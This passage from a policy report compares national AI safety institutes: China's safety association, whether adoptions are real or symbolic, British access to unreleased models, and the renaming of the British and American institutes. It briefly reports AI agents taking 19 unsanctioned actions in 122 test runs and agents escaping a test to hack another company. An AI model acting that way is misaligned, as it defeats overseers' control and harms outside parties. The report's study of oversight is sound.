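The Netherlands may soon provide a cleaner test of learning than Germany. Its prime minister, Rob Jetten, began with emulation, pointing to the institutes of other European countries. But his cabinet then asked for advice on the British model before committing, which few earlier adopters had done publicly. If the report due in December examines what the British institute achieved, where it failed and what Germany has struggled with, and the cabinet changes its plan as a result, that would clearly be learning. A decision not to found an institute could also count, if it were based on the evidence. But Jetten has already said what he wants, and the report may only be used to justify it.

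## China's different course

China had as much reason as Germany to want a testing body, because its companies build some of the world's most capable models. It sent a vice minister of science and technology to Bletchley Park and signed the declaration there. It also attended the Seoul summit but did not sign the Seoul Statement. Three years after Bletchley, it has no state institute like Britain's. An association of existing research bodies represents it abroad, while an older and much larger collection of laboratories, standards committees and regulators deals with AI at home.

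### The contenders of 2024

The idea of a Chinese institute became public in June 2024, when several Chinese scientists welcomed it at a conference in Beijing. That month Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who had briefed the UN Security Council on AI, announced a Chinese AI Safety Network. Zeng's slides *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI* list its web address, but accounts of Chinese AI policy record little else about it. In September, Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations that presented a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" as roughly analogous to a safety institute. A website with the same Chinese name already existed, but it named no people or organisations, according to *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) from DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy.

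Two cities also set up their own bodies. *AI Safety in China #17*, a newsletter issue from that autumn, reports that Shanghai created an AI safety and governance laboratory on 8 July and that Beijing created an institute, led by Zeng, on 3 September. The Beijing institute shortened its name to "Beijing-AISI" and hosted the British institute for a meeting in October. In *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*, Elmgren and Guest described the two bodies as competing for promotion to the national level, but neither was promoted.

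### The association

The China AI Safety and Development Association made its debut on 11 February 2025, at an official side event of the Paris summit. Its founding members were:

- Tsinghua University, whose address and phone number the association uses
- Peking University
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, two state-backed institutes that build models
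- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, a research institute that helped organise the launch
- the China Center for Information Industry Development and the think tank CAICT (China Academy of Information and Communications Technology), both under the industry ministry.

In its report on the launch (2025), Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance called the association "China's equivalent" to an AI safety institute and said the association would represent the Chinese side in dialogue with institutes around the world. The association's Chinese name, unlike its English one, puts "development" before "safety" and ends with a word that means "network". In October 2025 the association still had no website in Chinese.

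The association's relation to the state is unclear. The launch report said that the association had the Chinese government's support, but no official confirmed this publicly until July 2025. *Special Edition* (2025), by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that works on AI safety, identifies the official as Huo Fupeng, head of a centre at the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning body. In October 2025, AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) reported that the association had no dedicated staff or budget.

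The association does not test models, although some of its members do, so this report does not count China among the adopters. A coder who applied the function rule to CAICT might add it. The document the association presented in Paris is mostly about diplomacy. It calls for the UN to be the central platform for consultation, with safety institutes sharing good practice, and asks rich countries to help poorer ones test AI. But it also calls for early warning thresholds for systems that "may pose catastrophic or existential risks to humans". France and India had not mentioned the risk of AI escaping human control when they announced their institutes, so on paper the Chinese association was closer to the original British concerns than their institutes were.

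Its first major public activity was organising a session on development and safety at the July 2025 World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai. There it released a new version of safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies had made the previous December. The December commitments closely resembled those companies had signed in Seoul. The new version added commitments to take part in international dialogue and to prevent risks in "frontier fields", which it did not define. Concordia AI counted five new signatories, but AI Frontiers noted that DeepSeek, which had signed the first version, was missing from the second.

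A year later, on 18 July 2026, the association held a closed workshop on testing frontier models and protecting critical infrastructure. Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (2026) reports that more than 70 people attended, including delegates from Britain, the United States, Singapore, South Korea, India and the Netherlands. They discussed how countries might recognise one another's safety standards and what role safety institutes should play. Association members presented their own work on benchmarks, but the report mentions no test by the association itself.

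China also has a newer channel for AI diplomacy. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that a planned world AI organisation would in effect replace the association. Twenty-nine countries signed the organisation's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. So far it has mainly worked on training and computing for developing countries, and no major Western democracy has joined. Two days after the signing, the association was still presenting itself as China's representative to foreign safety institutes, so the prediction has not yet come true.

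### Who built it

The fullest account is *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a Carnegie Endowment study by Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025). Drawing on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and Communist Party documents, they conclude that a small group of well-connected experts built the association after the British and American institutes showed them a way to take part in international work on AI safety.

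The group included Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science; Xue Lan, who advises the State Council, China's cabinet; Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs; and Zeng. They were concerned about AI before the institutes existed. Fu led work on a set of AI principles in 2019, and Zeng signed a statement on the risk of human extinction from AI in May 2023. In July 2024, Yao and another prominent scientist, Zhang Ya-Qin, publicly called for a Chinese institute. The same month, the party leadership met and set the goal of creating a supervision system for AI safety, which some observers took as a sign that an institute would follow.

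Singer and colleagues are more tentative about why the government agreed. They think the party mainly wanted a place in global discussions and cared less about the risks themselves. This is plausible, since they note that the leaders' immediate priority was using AI to promote economic growth. But they could not establish which department had backed the association, and mention the National Development and Reform Commission as a possibility.

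### Why there is no Chinese institute

One explanation is that other organisations were already doing the work of an AI safety institute. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a 2024 survey by Elmgren and Guest, found several state-linked bodies with similar functions. CAICT has evaluated AI for outside parties since 2018. Its test platform checks models for gender bias, violent content and offences against "public order and morality". It apparently also checks whether the AI appeals for rights for itself. The Shanghai AI Laboratory published a benchmark that includes tests of whether models help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons. A national committee, TC260, writes the technical standards. Developers of public chatbots and image generators must also register with the government, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* counted 302 registered systems by the end of 2024.

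But Singapore and France also had testers before they had institutes. Singapore gave an existing centre a second title, and China could have done the same with CAICT. The testing already under way therefore better explains why China did not build a large new laboratory than why it did not name an existing body as its institute. The existing bodies also leave a gap in pre-release testing. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Paul Triolo writes that there is little public evidence that the Shanghai laboratory can demand other companies' models before release. The laboratory builds models too, so it would be judging its competitors.

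Exclusion from the Network may have removed another reason to found an institute. Elmgren and Guest point out that Beijing would have been embarrassed if it had copied a Western institution to join a Western-led group and then not been invited. This was a realistic fear, since some American officials had reportedly opposed inviting China even to Bletchley. In March 2025 the United States also put the Beijing Academy, one of the association's founders, on its Entity List, which restricts trade with foreign organisations.

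The timing counts against this explanation. The association appeared less than three months after the Network's first meeting, when China was no more likely to be invited than before. If exclusion had any effect by then, it may have encouraged China to create a counterpart. China also had other ways to talk to foreign governments. Some Chinese experts attended parts of the San Francisco meeting, and Singapore worked with the Beijing Academy on attacking models to find their weaknesses. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), from CISS, a Tsinghua research centre, reports that the Chinese and American leaders agreed in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. None of these contacts required an institute, and being left out of a diplomatic network gave China little reason not to test models at home.

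Singer and colleagues put more weight on the party's reluctance to choose one official voice. A coalition let the government avoid picking a winner among powerful institutions and keep its options open on regulation. The rivalry between Beijing and Shanghai and the association's unclear status support this explanation. Triolo adds that China also relies on overlapping bodies in semiconductors, quantum technology and biotechnology. *AI Safety in China #26* describes a newer example, the leadership of TC260's new group on AI safety. The head of the Shanghai laboratory chairs it, and his deputies come from CAICT, a police research institute and two cybersecurity bodies. However, a deadlock between rival agencies would have produced the same arrangement as a deliberate choice, and the structure alone cannot show which it was.

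The last explanation is that China cares more about developing AI than about making it safe. Officials softened the draft rules on generative AI before issuing them in July 2023, and leaders pushed companies to adopt AI quickly after DeepSeek's success in January 2025. *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control over AI as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. Alvin Graylin, another contributor to the 2026 conference report, heard from people close to the regulators that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information.

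These facts are good evidence about China's priorities, but Britain and France also wanted their AI companies to grow, and an institute with no power to regulate does little to slow companies down. Chinese officials have also become more openly worried since then. Concordia AI's newsletter reported in September 2026 that the country's AI regulator had flagged the risks of losing control of AI and of its use in biology. That same month, China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reported that the state security minister wanted a comprehensive system for controlling AI risks set up quickly. Yet the work is still divided among many bodies. If a lack of concern had been the main obstacle, there would probably be at least a plan for a central institute by now. The best explanation therefore seems to be the reluctance to choose one body, reinforced by the fact that several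 were already doing the work.

### Copying or separate development

The association is the evidence for emulation. Its founders described it by reference to foreign institutes and launched it in English at a summit, but did not give it the means to do what the British institute does. Sociologists would expect this of an organisation seeking legitimacy. The founders also wanted someone to represent China in talks, but this practical motive does not rule out emulation, since Japan's prime minister had a similar one in 2023. Coordination is a weaker explanation, because China had made no joint promise to found an institute and nobody had offered it a seat in the Network.

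Even so, the founders did not copy the British form closely. Singer and colleagues compare the association to the Canadian, French and Indian institutes, which also group existing organisations. But Zeng's slide already used the word "network" in September 2024, before Canada opened its institute and France and India announced theirs, so the structure more likely came from Chinese politics than from any of those three. The founders mainly borrowed the idea that a country should have a recognised counterpart to the institutes abroad.

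The case for independent problem-solving rests on China's domestic system, which began before the British institute opened. CAICT started its evaluations five years earlier, and China regulated recommendation algorithms in 2021, deepfakes in 2022 and generative AI in July 2023. Britain's example cannot have caused any of this. But the term fits imperfectly, because Chinese regulators were mostly trying to keep AI from producing politically unacceptable content, a different problem from the one the British institute was working on.

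Newer Chinese work on severe risks is less independent of foreign practice. In July 2025 the Shanghai laboratory and Concordia AI published tests of 18 leading models for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and deception. AI Frontiers noted that the risks and methods had moved closer to American and British practice, and that the laboratory had used Inspect, the British institute's free testing software. This is some evidence that Chinese researchers learned from abroad how to test models, but not that foreign examples shaped China's view of whether a country needs an institute.

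The argument for separate development has stronger evidence than the argument for emulation, because it depends on dates that anyone can check rather than on how the founders described their association to foreigners. Separate development also accounts for far more of what China does. Emulation still best describes the association itself, a small and mostly diplomatic addition to a system that China would have had anyway. Britain's clearest influence on Chinese testing so far may have come through Inspect, which a laboratory can download without belonging to any network.

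## Real institutes and institutes in name

A government could count as an adopter even if its institute had as little substance as China's association. Adoption is symbolic when a government takes the name or membership without the staff, money, access or work that the British example implies.

### Why form and work come apart

The idea comes from the sociology of organisations. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) distinguishes an organisation's formal structure (its departments, job titles and stated goals) from what its people actually do. Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations often adopt a structure because society considers it proper, and that this brings them legitimacy and money whether or not the structure works. For example, a company can reassure investors with economic forecasts even if nobody there reads or believes them.

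An organisation like this has a problem if anyone compares its structure with its work. Meyer and Rowan thought most such organisations solve it by "decoupling" the two. The organisations keep the structure, let the work diverge from it and avoid inspections that would expose the gap. They also choose goals they are almost certain to meet. Hospitals, for instance, promise to treat patients rather than cure them. Meyer and Rowan illustrated this theory with examples but did not test it systematically.

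They expected decoupling mostly where outsiders find it hard to judge an organisation's output. AI safety institutes fit that description well, because if an institute prevents a disaster, nobody can be sure that the disaster would otherwise have happened.

Emulation predicts symbolic adoption better than learning does, because an emulating government wants others to see that it has what respected countries have. Foreign governments can see a name, a director and a seat in the Network more easily than they can see whether forty engineers are testing models, so an emulating government has little reason to pay for the engineers. A government that has learned from Britain wants the kind of results British testers get, which it can't get from a name alone.

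The reverse inference, from an institute in name only to emulation, is harder. A government might found such an institute because it had learned that institutes are cheap and popular, or because this was the cheapest way to keep a summit promise. It might also have planned a real institute and run out of money. And a government that emulates others and has plenty of money may copy the laboratory as well as the name.

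Institutes that exist mostly in name can also become real over time. Meyer and Rowan, who took no position on whether decoupling does harm overall, observed that people who publicly vouch for an organisation often work behind the scenes to make it succeed. Japan's institute may be an example, since the government now plans to give it much more demanding work.

### Six measures

To tell a working institute from a symbolic one, researchers should look for things that are expensive or hard to fake:

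- **Annual budget.** A launch grant can pay for an opening and a website, but testing every new generation of models costs money each year.
- **Technical staff.** These are people who can run a test, as opposed to administrators or officials on loan from other work.
- **Access before release.** Anyone can test a public model. Companies show unreleased ones to very few outsiders.
- **Published evaluations.** Other experts can check these and judge how good they are.
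- **Legal basis.** A statute makes an institute harder to abolish and may let it demand models or information.
- **A route from finding to action.** Somebody with authority has to receive a worrying result and be able to do something about it.

The first table covers funding and staff. A dash means that no figure is established, not necessarily that the government keeps it secret.

| Jurisdiction | Annual budget | One-off or multi-year money | Staff |
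|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | – | £100 million (2023); a further £120 million (October 2026) | Over 100 technical staff (October 2026) |
| United States | $10 million (2024/25) | – | About a dozen (October 2024) |
| Japan | Unclear in 2024 | – | About 30 (2025), with plans to double |
| European Union | – | €46.5 million to set up (2024) | About 60 of all kinds (2024) |
| Canada | C$10 million on average | C$50 million over five years (2024) | – |
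| Singapore | – | S$50 million for the host centre (2022) | – |
| France | Unclear in 2024, for an earlier body | – | Staff of existing bodies (2025) |
| Germany | – | – | Staff of two agencies (2026) |
| South Korea, India, Kenya, Australia | – | – | – |

Several of these figures are easy to misread. In 2024 the Centre for Future Generations listed British funding as £100 million, secured until 2030, and Araujo and colleagues repeated the figure in their comparison. Elsewhere in its brief, the think tank explained that £100 million was the initial investment and that the government had also promised to keep yearly funding at its 2024/25 level until 2030. The total is therefore more than £100 million, and spreading that figure over seven years, which gives about £14 million a year, understates the funding.

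The newer British funding has a similar problem. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promises the institute an additional £120 million. It also gives a project on AI and jobs £10 million "per year", so the £120 million is presumably a total for several years. Singapore's grant predates its institute by two years.

A budget alone is a poor guide to what an institute can do. Canada's institute has an average budget of C$10 million, or roughly US$7 million, not far below the American institute's budget in 2024. Yet the American institute tested two unreleased models that year with about a dozen staff, while Canada's has no documented model runs in any of the Network's joint exercises. The American institute could draw on the rest of NIST, and the leading companies had agreed to work with it.

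The second table covers the other four measures. "Not shown" means only that no public evidence has turned up.

| Jurisdiction | Access before release | Published technical work | Legal basis | Route from finding to action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Regular but voluntary (2026) | Regular test results (2024–2026) | None | Reports to ministers |
| United States | Voluntary agreements (since August 2024) | Results for two unreleased models (2024) | No founding law | Official guidance from NIST |
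| Japan | Not shown | Guides, a testing tool and joint tests (2024–2026) | Indirect, through the AI Promotion Act (2025) | Planned support for government investigations (2026) |
| European Union | Not shown | Code of practice (2025) | AI Act (2024) | Enforcement against companies (from August 2026) |
| Canada | Not shown | Work on methods (2026) | None | Not shown |
| Singapore | Not shown | Joint tests that it helped lead (2024–2026) | Designation by a regulator (2024) | Advice to that regulator |
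| South Korea | Not shown | Work with Singapore on agents | AI Basic Act (in force 2026) | The ministry can use its methods to judge companies |
| Kenya | Not shown | Researchers' contributions to joint tests (2025) | Not shown | Not shown |
| India | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| France | Not shown | A paper on methods (2026) | No legal personality of its own (2025) | Steered by offices for security and industry |
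| Australia | Not shown | Contributions to the Network's guidance (2026) | Not shown | Advice on new laws |
| Germany | Not shown | None yet | No statute yet (2026) | Undecided (2026) |

Only Britain and the United States have shown that companies give them models before release. Singapore may come closest. The Centre for Future Generations reported in 2024 that Singapore had red-teamed a frontier model, but that model may already have been released.

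### Scoring Britain and South Korea

The British and South Korean institutes have different strengths. South Korea's has published little, but it has a legal mandate that Britain's lacks. Each institute could receive zero, one or two points on each measure.

| Measure | Two points for | United Kingdom | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | Funding secured for several years | 2 | 1 |
| Technical staff | More than 50 | 2 | 1 |
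| Access before release | Regular access to several companies' models | 2 | 0 |
| Published evaluations | A regular series on frontier models | 2 | 1 |
| Legal basis | A statute with power to demand models | 0 | 1 |
| Route to action | An authority that can use its work to enforce rules | 1 | 2 |
| **Total** | | **9** | **6** |

Britain's first four scores are easy to defend. The government has promised funding until 2030, and the AI Security Institute reports more than 100 technical staff and priority access to leading models. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, told Parliament in October 2025 that the institute had tested over 30 models (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The institute also publishes results regularly. Britain gets no points for legal basis because no statute supports the institute's work.

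Britain gets only one point for its route to action because its institute has good access to ministers but little power over companies. In September 2026 the minister's statement to Parliament, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), cited the institute's finding on how fast models' cyber skills were growing. In November the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote directly to the prime minister, and his office published the letter the next day.

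South Korea's institute must have some money and staff, but it gets only one point for each because the amounts are not established. It gets none for access and one for its published work. It gets one for its legal mandate, because the mandate carries no regulatory powers, and two for its route to action, because the science ministry can use the institute's methods to enforce the law.

Anyone who cares more about legal power than technical skill can give the last two measures extra weight. If each of them counts *w* times and the others count once, the totals are

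United Kingdom: 8 + *w*

South Korea: 3 + 3*w*

South Korea overtakes Britain when 3 + 3*w* is greater than 8 + *w*, or when *w* is above 2.5. Britain still leads by 10 to 9 with double weight, but South Korea leads by 12 to 11 with triple weight. If South Korea's budget and staff turned out to deserve full marks, it would overtake Britain at any weight above 1.5. The EU's AI Office would gain even more from a higher weight, because it can enforce a law itself.

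The better weighting depends on what a government wants. A government needs skilled testers more than legal powers if it wants to know what the newest models can do, but it needs some way to compel companies if it wants them to behave differently. Adding up points also hides how law and skill depend on each other, since a power to demand models is little use to an institute that can't test them. If the points were multiplied instead, both institutes would score zero, because Britain's has no statute and South Korea's has no access.

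### Where the measures mislead

A low score may reflect a sensible choice. A country without frontier developers can read British and American results for free, and it may do more good by testing public models in its own languages. The measures should therefore apply to the work a government says its institute is for, as with India and Kenya.

This defence doesn't work for a government that says its institute will test frontier models. A thorough test costs about as much in Nairobi or Ottawa as in London, because the computing bill doesn't depend on a country's population. A small country that can't afford this can still specialise or share the work.

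New institutes also need time. Britain's inherited a working team and still took six months after opening to publish its first test results. The American institute took about nine months after its first senior appointments. It therefore seems fair to wait at least a year after an institute starts work before judging its output. Germany's began in August 2026, so its empty row means very little so far. India announced its institute in January 2025, and its lack of visible results is becoming harder to excuse, though public evidence about it is thin and ministry records might well fill some of the gaps.

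Secrecy is harder to deal with. Institutes withhold results that could help somebody build a weapon, and companies want to protect unreleased products. When an MP asked which companies had given the British institute early access to their latest models, the government replied that it did not give a "running commentary" on testing (Narayan 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence*). Published reports therefore understate what the institute does. The same could be true of the South Korean or Indian institute.

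But Meyer and Rowan would expect a hollow organisation to avoid inspection too. From outside, an institute hiding sensitive work can look the same as one hiding that it has none. Researchers need confirmation from somebody else, such as a company, a foreign partner or a parliamentary committee with access to classified material. Britain has some confirmation of this kind. Whittaker reports in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that in October 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI both described work with the British and American institutes on strengthening their models' safeguards.

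Parliament has had a harder time inspecting the institute. In September 2026, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, to complain that a request to meet in July had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The institute was dealing that summer with AI agents that had misbehaved during its own tests, so the delay may not have been the avoidance that Meyer and Rowan described. The committee reported in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) that the institute appeared before it in October, on the same day as OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind.

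The institute's handling of the agents' misbehaviour is better evidence. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, and made the failure public. An organisation that cared mostly about appearances would not have looked for such a number or published it.

### The argument over voluntary access

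The British institute's lack of legal power caused trouble early on. In 2024 a committee of MPs found that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, although companies had agreed at Bletchley to such testing. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that the committee wanted the next government to name any company that had refused.

The voluntary system worked best in April 2026, with the tests of Claude Mythos. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the British institute released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model and that security experts cited them widely. A formal legal request probably would not have produced results faster.

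Five months later the institute lost some of its access. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. An American official said that the companies were American and the government wanted to secure its own systems first. Anthropic had already withheld a model called Mythos 5.1. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

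Prime Minister Andy Burnham faced questions in the House of Commons about Anthropic's decision (AJ Bell, *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*). The White House then reversed its position, as The Straits Times reported on 12 October (*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). The same day, the AI minister confirmed in a speech that testing had resumed, including of Google's Gemini 4 Argon (Muncaster, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, 2026).

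Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, counting from the first press report of the request to the first report of its reversal. The real gap was probably longer, since Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 before the first report appeared. They conclude that the institute can no longer count on early access, and suggest that it put more effort into work that doesn't require such access, including research on verification and support for British testing companies.

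In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to the AI minister, the chair of Parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents had escaped a test and hacked another company. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in British rules. One was the lack of statutory powers for model access. Others included the lack of independent verification of companies' safety claims, mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop dangerous development or use.

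Relying on companies' goodwill may also distort what an institute does with the access it gets. Wählisch points out that a company can mention government testing in its reports without disclosing what the testers found or whether they thought its response was good enough. The public may then take the test as an endorsement.

In its defence, the government argues that knowledge matters at least as much as law. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), the minister recalled that Parliament passed laws to protect children in factories during the Industrial Revolution, but that these achieved little until it created an inspectorate in 1833. He also promised to legislate "wherever necessary". The factory comparison supports his case for expertise, but also his critics, because the inspectors had a law to enforce.

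A better argument for voluntary access is that companies may give a trusted partner more than any statute would require. Some AI companies told the Centre for Future Generations that they worked with the British institute because it did the best work, not because it was first. Companies that find testers useful may offer them engineers' time, early versions of a model and details of its safeguards. If the law forced them to cooperate, they might hand over only what it specified and leave the questions to their lawyers.

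The events of September also show the limits of a British law. Anthropic had made Mythos 5.1 available only to certain American organisations, so a rule that required testing before release in Britain would not have applied. A broader rule might have made the company choose between British law and a request from its own government, and it would probably have followed the request.

Even so, the case for some legal backing seems stronger after 2026. The government can't show that the voluntary system works while it refuses to say which companies take part. A modest law could require companies to disclose whether they had offered a model for testing before selling it in Britain, and to explain any refusal. That would leave cooperation largely voluntary but let Parliament see when it failed. The government's announced changes to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill mainly cover reporting and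 reviewing serious incidents, so they would help after something had gone wrong rather than before a release.

### How many adoptions are substantive

By a lenient standard, an institute is substantive if it has staff and has published at least one piece of technical work or guidance. Eight of the twelve jurisdictions meet this standard: Britain, the United States, Japan, the EU, Canada, Singapore, South Korea and France. Australia will probably be next, since its institute has already contributed to the Network's guidance. Germany's institute is too new to judge. India and Kenya do not meet the standard on the available evidence.

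A strict definition of a real institute would require technical staff, access to unreleased models from more than one company, and published results from testing them. Only the British and American institutes meet it. Neither would qualify if the definition also required a legal power to demand models. The EU has legal powers over the companies, but there is no evidence that its AI Office has tested an unreleased model.

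No government that clearly followed Britain has shown that it tests unreleased models, the work that most distinguishes the British institute. This excludes the United States, which was closer to a co-founder than a follower. The name and the Network spread much further than this testing, as emulation would predict. However, companies decide who sees unreleased models, and in September 2026 the White House influenced their decisions. A government could therefore hire a hundred engineers and still fail the strict threshold, so failing it is only weak evidence that a government wanted only the name.

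## How Britain and the United States changed their institutes

The British and American institutes, the only two known to test unreleased models, no longer have the word "safety" in their names. A government can separately change an institute's name, the written mandate that sets out its tasks, and the work its staff actually do, including which dangers they test for and who sees the results. A new name is therefore weak evidence of a new purpose. An institute can also lose much of its influence without changing its name.

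### Britain's new name

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. According to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, his department said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, a military research agency, and its criminal misuse team would do research with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

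Sunak had mentioned all of these dangers in his speech of October 2023. Kyle's additions, work on crime and closer ties to the defence and interior ministries, were mostly organisational. The main subject he dropped was bias, which Sunak had promised the institute would look at along with misinformation. The government said the renamed institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This narrowed the mandate but probably changed little about the testing of unreleased models, since the tests published in 2024 had not covered bias.

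The change looked bigger because Britain had just joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris summit declaration. UKAuthority noted a controversy over signs that the government was losing interest in AI safety.

The institute's research since then gives little support to that suspicion. Its best-known study, published in *Science* in December 2025 and still featured on the institute's home page, examined how chatbots change people's political views. It found that training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive but also less accurate. The institute also found that nearly 10% of people in Britain used chatbots and similar systems for emotional purposes every week. Neither subject was among the examples Kyle's department gave for the new name.

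Loss of control has also become more prominent. The British Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reported in October that the institute and the National Cyber Security Centre were studying how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. These incidents could unfold faster and spread further than the emergencies governments usually prepare for.

The following month the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, warned Prime Minister Andy Burnham in a letter that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work for more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Burnham read parts of the letter aloud to a parliamentary committee, and one of his questioners published a transcript (Byrne, *Today’s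 AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). In it, the directors write that companies now use AI to build their next models, and that it is highly uncertain whether AI could eventually build more capable AI with no human involvement.

Rishi Sunak played down the risk of losing control of AI when he was prime minister in 2023. In 2026, the directors of Britain's institute, by then renamed the AI Security Institute, were raising that risk with the prime minister.

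### Which department the British institute answers to

Burnham broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in July 2026. At the end of November, the AI Security Institute's web page for the letter to Burnham still misleadingly described the institute as part of that department and carried the department's logo. According to the government's page for the former department, it "existed until 2026" and its responsibilities went to three other departments.

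The institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates policy across government. *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), a government fact sheet published on 22 July, announced the move along with the transfer of AI strategy and public-sector AI adoption. The reorganisation also created an Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, made up of Downing Street, the core of the Cabinet Office and a new AI Taskforce. The Cabinet Office has acted as the institute's parent department since then. In September it announced that Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, would become the institute's vice-chair (Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026)). The website is therefore out of date. The minister responsible for the institute is Kanishka Narayan.

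The move attracted less attention than the new name but may matter more. It brings the testers closer to the person who would have to act on an alarming result. It also makes it easier for a prime minister to redirect the institute, which no statute protects.

### The American mandate, clause by clause

In May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* described an early draft of a press release that kept "safety" in the American institute's name and left its responsibilities largely unchanged, including work with other countries. On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instead announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Nobody has publicly explained why "safety" was dropped.

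Some supporters of AI safety were relieved, because the institute had narrowly escaped large cuts earlier that year. In a statement published in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name".

The written mandate does not fully support this. Lutnick gave the institute six tasks, which NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still lists under a later name. The table compares these tasks with what the institute did or promised under Biden.

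| Subject | Under Biden, 2023–2024 | Under Trump, from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Safety testing, watermarking, privacy and algorithmic discrimination | Measuring and improving security, and helping industry write voluntary standards |
| Testing with companies | Dangerous capabilities and safeguards, under voluntary agreements | Unclassified tests of national security risks, under voluntary agreements, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" |
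| Comparing countries | No separate task | Capabilities of American and "adversary" systems, use of foreign systems, and the state of international competition |
| Flaws in foreign systems | No separate task | Backdoors, other hidden behaviour and foreign influence in adversaries' systems |
| Other federal agencies | Joint work on national security testing | Joint work with defence, energy, homeland security, science policy and intelligence bodies |
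| Other governments | Building a network of institutes | Guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, and ensuring American dominance of standards |

The tasks of testing with companies and working with other agencies changed least. The examples given for "demonstrable risks", however, are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. In 2025, an official could have used that phrase to rule out work on loss of control as too speculative. That would be harder now, after AI agents escaped a test in 2026 and hacked another company.

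The guidance clause narrowed more clearly, since it no longer covers privacy and discrimination. This was part of a wider policy. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its risk framework. The two clauses on foreign systems are new and, in practice, mostly about China.

The last clause is the biggest change. The institute originally existed partly to help governments agree on how to test AI, and now it has to represent American interests against foreign rules. The EU's AI Office, for example, is a fellow member of the Network, but it also enforces a law that American companies must follow. If American testers tell their European colleagues that a test is unreliable, the Europeans may wonder whether this is a technical judgement or an argument for weaker regulation.

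The American institute arguably served national interests under the Biden administration too, since that administration also presented its approach as a model for the world, and common testing standards help American companies sell abroad. But resisting other countries' laws gives a testing body a reason to play down what it finds, unlike persuading those countries to adopt its methods.

### "Super Intelligence"

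On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* reported that the change applied across the executive branch. NIST updated its main AI page, now titled *Super intelligence*, the next day. By late October the US safety institute had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

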